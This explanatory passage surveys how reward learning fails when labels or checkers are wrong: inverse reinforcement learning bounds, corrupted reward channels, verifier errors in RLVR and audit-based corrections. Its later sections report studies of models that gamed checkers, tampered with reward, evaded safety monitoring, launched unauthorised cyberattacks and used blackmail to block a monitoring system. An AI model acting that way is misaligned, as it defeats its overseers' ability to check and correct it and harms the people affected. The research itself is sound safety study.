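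Under two further assumptions, the error has a limit. The reward has adjustable numbers $\theta$, and the first assumption is that a single value $\theta^*$ fits the person's behaviour best. The second, strong log-concavity, roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as a number in the reward rises does not become attractive again as it rises further. The inferred value $\tilde\theta$ then satisfies

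$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$ from the real behaviour $\pi^*$, averaged over the states the person visits, and $c$ measures the strength of the log-concavity. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The limit can be very loose. For people who discount the future more heavily than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

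$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 400. For comparison, the divergence between someone who slips 10% of the time in a two-way choice and someone who chooses at random is 0.37.

The errors in Hong and colleagues' experiments were much smaller. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or were too impatient. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Ten real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then gradually moved the learner's assumed model of the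 players from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The reward error fell steadily, with no sign of a small mismatch causing a large error.

Hong and colleagues disagree with Skalse and Abate partly because they measure error differently. When the owner's choices shift from 51% to 49%, the inferred difference in value changes from $0.04/\beta$ to $-0.04/\beta$. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error because $\theta$ barely changes, while Skalse and Abate would count it as a complete reversal. A robot that only has to make this one choice would lose little value by getting it wrong.

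The assumption of a unique reward matters more. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to find only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. A reward defined this way cannot include the offsetting 99 and −100 in the basket example. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples, but the true reward must then be among those that remain. The favourable result also applies only to small mismatches. An owner who wrongly uses the sofa 60% of the time is far from the Boltzmann model of someone who prefers the shelf, so the bound allows a large error.

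A learner can also reduce the ambiguity by watching people in more than one environment. If toys often fall out of the basket, an owner who gets a reward of 99 for every attempt to put one in would keep trying. If the owner doesn't, the learner can rule that reward out. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Their method tries each available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations where they would add the most information about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

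Their theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known rationality parameter. If the expert departs from the model, the error bound gains a term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Hong and colleagues hoped for this kind of proportional relationship, but here it relies on varied environments instead of the assumption that only one reward fits.

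### Choices based on unrecorded information

A person can also look biased because the data omit information they acted on. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a Boltzmann learner infers that B is better for everyone and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time, even though they never do.

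Benac and colleagues calculate how much missing information it would take to make the recorded actions look optimal. They first fit one reward to all the recordings and freeze it. They then adjust the reward separately for each recording, penalising large adjustments. Each adjustment can vary between regions of the state space. They use the average size of the adjustment per recording to measure how much information may be missing.

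They tested this on simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment, and intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The table shows how often the learned policy matched the expert's action. The navigation results cover only the regions where the paths divide.

| Data | What is hidden or recorded | Match before | Match after | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
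| Navigation | One hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one feature recorded | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All available features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

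The better match is weak evidence by itself, because each recording gets an adjustment fitted to its own actions. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative, because they varied with the number of hidden facts, not the number of decisions, and in intensive care they barely changed when the researchers added features that predict little.

The method assumes the experts are competent, so it treats a real mistake as a sign of missing information. If ten of the tidying robot's 100 demonstrators pushed the toys under the sofa, the method would calculate how strong an unrecorded reason they must have had. That would be appropriate if a visiting toddler had been climbing the shelves that day, but not if the demonstrators were merely in a hurry, and the recordings would look the same in both cases.

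## Systematic label errors, and those the agent can exploit

A robot that learns from a checker's labels instead of demonstrations can search for whatever the checker accepts. Suppose the checker is the robot's owner, who has one blind spot that makes one untidy room in a hundred look tidy. A classifier that sorts photographs by the owner's standard will make the same mistake on 1% of untidy rooms. A robot that tries many ways of leaving a room will eventually find the blind spot, get rewarded, and keep leaving rooms that way. The false-positive rate on its failures then rises from 1% towards 100%, although the owner judges rooms exactly as before.

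### Rewards that are corrupt in a few states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a general form. Each state has a true reward $R(s)$, which the designer intends, and an observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(R(s)\big),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, water from the shower makes a household robot's reward sensor fail, so the robot gets the highest possible reward just for staying there. They judge an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards.

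If the corruption can take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, for example, but the reward for baking might be the false one. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image in which the true reward is $1-R(s)$ and the corruption function undoes the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

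Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to protect the agent. Suppose it can move freely among ten states and stay in any of them. The true rewards range from 0.1 to 1, many of the states are good, and at most two are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state with the highest observed reward. That state's true reward may be only 0.1, while the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. The agent then loses 0.9 at every step indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can do just as badly even if it knows the limit and reasons correctly about which states may be corrupt. After seeing all the observed rewards, it still prefers one state, and two corrupt states are enough for that state to have a true reward of 0.1 while another has a true reward of 1.

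They found two partial remedies, one of which is to choose at random among the states that look good. If a hundred states look good and two are corrupt, the agent spends about 2% of its time in corrupt ones. This helps the tidying robot little, because it has only three outcomes to choose from and one of them is wrong.

The other remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most $q$ states give corrupt readings, more than $2q$ viewpoints on the same state guarantee that the majority is right (three are sufficient when $q = 1$), and one viewpoint known to be safe is enough. This works when the fault depends on where the agent is, as with a camera that fails in the shower, but not when the judgement itself is wrong. For example, an owner who never looks under the sofa will miss a mess there whether they judge the room in person, on video or from memory.

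### When accepted errors take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how such errors spread during training. They divide an agent's responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assume that the checker accepts everything correct. If $p_G$ is the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ that of an accepted error, the average reward is

$$p = p_G + p_H.$$

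Training raises $p$, but the reward is the same however $p$ divides between the two. Let $q = p_H/p$ be the share of errors among accepted responses. Writing a dot for the rate of change,

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the gain in correctness from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss as accepted responses shift towards errors. When the loss is larger than the gain, correctness falls even though reward rises.

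To find out when $q$ grows, they model training as a continuous movement of the network's parameters in the direction that raises $p$ fastest. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the directions that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The share of errors grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ because errors that are already common contribute more to each update. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. For example, a robot that gets better at clearing the floor gets better at both shelving and hiding, and the first term is positive if it improves faster at hiding than at shelving.

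In the simplest policy, with one adjustable number per group, the condition reduces to $p_H > p_G$, so the more common kind of accepted response crowds out the other. Suppose a robot starts by putting the toys on a shelf in 10% of sessions, hiding them under the sofa in 20% and leaving them out in 70%, and the owner accepts the first two outcomes. Under this model, the share of properly tidied rooms first rises to about 17%, which would make training appear to be working, then falls towards zero as the robot hides the toys more often. If the starting rates for shelf and sofa were swapped, the robot would learn to put the toys on the shelf. Rad and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model of GRPO, where the correct solution that is most common at the start crowds out the other correct ones.

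Errors can also become dominant when they start as a minority of accepted responses, as Moya and colleagues showed in simulated tasks with a single choice per situation. When errors initially made up 10% of accepted responses, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

### What the checker's labels cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues ask whether a careful observer could catch this from the training data. Their observer has a record of every task, response, label, probability and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the checker's labels. They compare two hypotheses that fit the labels, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are errors. Since the hypotheses agree on every label, training proceeds identically under both, and three limits follow.

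An alarm that depends only on this record goes off equally often whether or not there are errors, so it cannot detect them. Even an observer who knows that errors exist can't tell which responses are wrong. For any accepted response, some hypothesis that fits the record makes the observer's verdict wrong at least half the time. No adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer errors without also risking fewer correct responses, because the record fits equally well if the two groups are swapped, and an update that removes errors under one hypothesis then removes correct responses under the other. This limit applies to the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy, since that penalty depends only on the policy and the labels.

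The tidying robot faces the same problem with the sofa and the acceptable cupboard, and a full training history does not solve it. But these results rule out only guarantees that hold under every hypothesis. An owner who knows that hidden toys don't count has information from outside the record, and so does a programmer who reads a solution and sees that it ignores half of the task.

### Correcting with audits

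An audit supplies such information by revealing whether an accepted response is correct. A simple correction is to lower the probability of the errors that audits find, but this can also lower the probability of correct responses, because the same network parameters produce both. In a simulation, this correction at first made both rarer.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. With $g$ for the gradient of $p$, the correction is

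$$u = -\lambda v, \qquad v = \nabla p_H - \frac{g\cdot\nabla p_H}{\|g\|^2}\,g,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because $v$ is at right angles to $g$, acceptance keeps rising at the rate it would have had at that moment. Any probability that the correction takes from errors must then go to correct responses. Errors decline and correct responses increase when

$$\lambda\|v\|^2 > g\cdot\nabla p_H,$$

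that is, when the correction outweighs the pull of the reward towards errors. If the network has no way of making errors rarer except by making all accepted responses rarer, $v$ is zero and the correction does nothing.

The guarantee assumes that audits cover every error the policy produces, that the auditor is always right and that the checker never rejects a correct response. It also assumes exact gradients, but real training uses estimates. When auditing everything is impractical, the trainer can audit a random selection and divide each error found by its chance of selection. This is the same weighting as for missing labels, with the advantage that the trainer knows the probabilities because it sets them. Small probabilities still produce large, erratic weights, and the guarantee does not cover errors that the trainer never audits.

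Moya and colleagues tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when auditors checked every accepted response, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

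The second figure is more informative, because full auditing already gives the true label of every accepted response, and a trainer could use those labels as the reward. But the task contained one planted shortcut, and the audits were never wrong, whereas an auditor with the same blind spot as the checker would provide no correction.

### Random and exploitable errors compared

Egashira and colleagues built different errors into an otherwise perfect checker and used it to train two language models on sums of decimal numbers. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved on its first try after training. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

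| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing a certain polite opening | 64.3 | 54.3 |
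| Passes anything containing a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and continued to improve. The exploitable false positives did much more damage than random ones. With the tolerant checker, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about training step 50. Almost every response then received the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

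The two trigger words had very different effects because the model answered in a different style with each. The polite opening usually came before ordinary, correct arithmetic. With the programming word, the model wrote something that looked like code and then an invented output, so training on that word destroyed its ability to add. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse than average the responses containing the trigger are, by the true standard.

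They trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that were common at the start caused collapse if they went with bad answers and a plateau if they went with good ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them, while rare phrases that went with good answers spread along with the correct solutions.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed the trained models. A checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer passed fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted errors on both sides, but it produced worse models because one-sided errors push every answer in the same direction.

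An error that earns a reward only some of the time is much less dangerous. When the programming word earned a reward in 80% of cases, training was slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training was almost as good as with a perfect checker. A correct answer always earns the reward, so a model that can solve more than half of the problems earns more by solving them than by using a trigger that works half the time.

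The owner of the tidying robot could use this. The robot passes for 0.8 of its time if it puts things on the low shelf, and for all of its time if it puts them under the sofa. If the owner looks under the sofa in more than a fifth of inspections, chosen at random, the share for the sofa falls below 0.8 and the shelf becomes the better choice. This works only if the robot can't tell which inspections will be thorough and can already use the shelf reasonably well.

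Errors in real checkers do not always have a trigger that an agent can learn. In a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small model on 250 Python tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two models differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of rewarded false positives did not grow during 400 training steps, or when training continued to 800.

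About half of the rewarded false positives were programs with real bugs, but the bugs had little in common. Each wrong program passed the weak tests for its own task, and learning to write it didn't help the model earn reward on other tasks. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang tested models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and makes no claim beyond that scale. A more capable model might learn to exploit weak tests across tasks by no longer handling the cases they leave out.

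### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

The wrong answer keys on which the forward correction failed come from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). The keys were wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had given. An earlier team had built such a dataset and reported that training on it worked nearly as well as training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked the keys and removed 16.4% of the data because those answers were actually right. They then trained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

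The model's MATH-500 score fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys in training grew. Compared with training on correct keys, it lost 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. With every key wrong, the model scored about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. When it could try each problem several times, it solved fewer problems than before training.

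Noise correction fails here because it applies the same error rates to every question. When a question has a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. The false-negative rate on that question is 1, so $J$ for that question cannot be positive. Suppose half of the keys are wrong, and on those questions 60% of the model's wrong answers match the key. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, the overall false-negative rate is 0.5 and the overall false-positive rate is 0.3, so the overall $J$ is 0.2. The backward correction then multiplies every update by five, including the updates that push the model towards wrong keys.

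Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including the forward correction, with half of the answer keys wrong. None did appreciably better than plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys. Performance did not collapse, though, because a wrong key rewards one answer to one question, so the model has no general trick to learn.

Human labeling mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, then corrected the errors they found in 62% of them. Five models had 5 to 12% lower accuracy when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones. In both cases, only checking the labels themselves recovered the loss.

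### How well the defences have been tested

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The last row of the table comes from Moya and colleagues, and the other rows come from the survey.

| Defence | Evidence in its favour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates | Gains of about 1 to 7 points with real checkers | No test on exploitable errors; fails on the model's own mistakes |
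| Training a judge to reject known triggers | Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses disappeared | A new search found triggers that still passed 9% to 31% of the time |
| Checks designed for one loophole | Label and truth stayed together in logic puzzles | Other loopholes stay open |
| Repairing weak tests | Fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the reward for wrong programs | Covers only the tests that someone audits |
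| Securing the grading software | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Most tests involved no training |
| Using a perfect checker at intervals | Every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay; every second step prevented collapse | The model kept producing the trigger |
| Penalising internal signs of a shortcut | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts | One exploit; only 12% of programming problems solved |
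| Audit correction | 95.2% correct with a quarter of accepted responses audited | One planted shortcut and perfect audits |

The results for judges show that closing a known loophole removes the behaviour that exploited it, but the agent still gains from finding another. Most of these defences have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi found no defence shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

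### What goal the agent learns from wrong labels

The damage described so far is to performance on the training task, but wrong labels may also change what the agent pursues elsewhere. Suppose the owner has passed many rooms that had toys under the sofa. The robot might have learned to use the shelves and treat the sofa as an exception, to clear the floor by any means, or to get rooms marked "pass". All three goals can produce the same behaviour in the playroom. In a room without a sofa, a robot with the first goal uses a shelf, and one with the second may push the toys under a rug. A robot with the third goal does whatever it expects the owner to pass, which might include showing the camera an old photograph if the owner judges by camera.

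One argument for expecting the agent to learn the third goal, "do what gets a pass", is that it is a single rule. It covers every blind spot, whereas the intended goal needs another exception for each one. It also covers false negatives, which a robot that cared only about tidiness would keep getting. This advantage grows as training becomes more varied, because an exception learned in one environment brings no extra reward in an environment with a different flaw, while an agent that works out how each environment is graded can get more reward in all of them.

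This argument applies only to agents that can form some idea of their checker. A robot whose network registers only toys and furniture cannot represent its owner's judgement. Language models can form such an idea, and OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting.

Another objection is that training reinforces behaviour and not the reasons for it, so it may produce only a collection of habits. The models that learned to start with a polite phrase still did mostly correct arithmetic, and there is no evidence that they understood how the checker worked. The argument also does not imply that random errors lead to label-seeking. Random errors are unpredictable, so as long as $J$ is positive, the best way to get passes is to succeed.

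In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments it knew to be exploitable, all from the company's actual training. In simulated tests, the model went far beyond repeating the tricks that had worked in training. It carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Yet it remained aligned in tests without a clear grader. The researchers conclude that the model seeks reward within the current episode.

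This is the strongest evidence for the third goal, but a model would behave the same way if it had kept the intended goal with one very broad exception for situations in which something is grading it. The motive is also uncertain. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and notes that a model might value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The experiment also does not show how many flawed environments it takes to produce such a model, because the researchers picked environments with known flaws.

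The labels do not fully determine what the agent learns. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it had to cheat to pass, and gave it hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to cheat also became more willing to do harm in unrelated situations, such as by framing a colleague or using blackmail to block a new monitoring system. Models that never learned to cheat did not show this change.

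Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with an added instruction saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case. The models cheated just as much, but they scored about the same on tests of wider misconduct as models that had never cheated. The instruction had changed only the meaning of the rewarded behaviour. An earlier replication by another team, with other models, found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the effect may not be general.

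Training the model beforehand to approve of cheating did not reduce its later misconduct. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploiting tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Its answers then endorsed the practice, even when challenged. After learning to cheat, however, it had misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents.

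Other documents, which linked cheating to particular ethical views, did lead the cheating models to express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the one between cheating and being a bad actor. On this account, a language model rewarded for cheating draws on what it already associates with cheats, rather than learning the intended goal with an exception or simply the goal of passing. The effect would then also depend on the kind of false positive. The buggy programs in Zhang's experiment read as honest attempts, so rewarding them may carry no such association, but that experiment did not test for wider misconduct.
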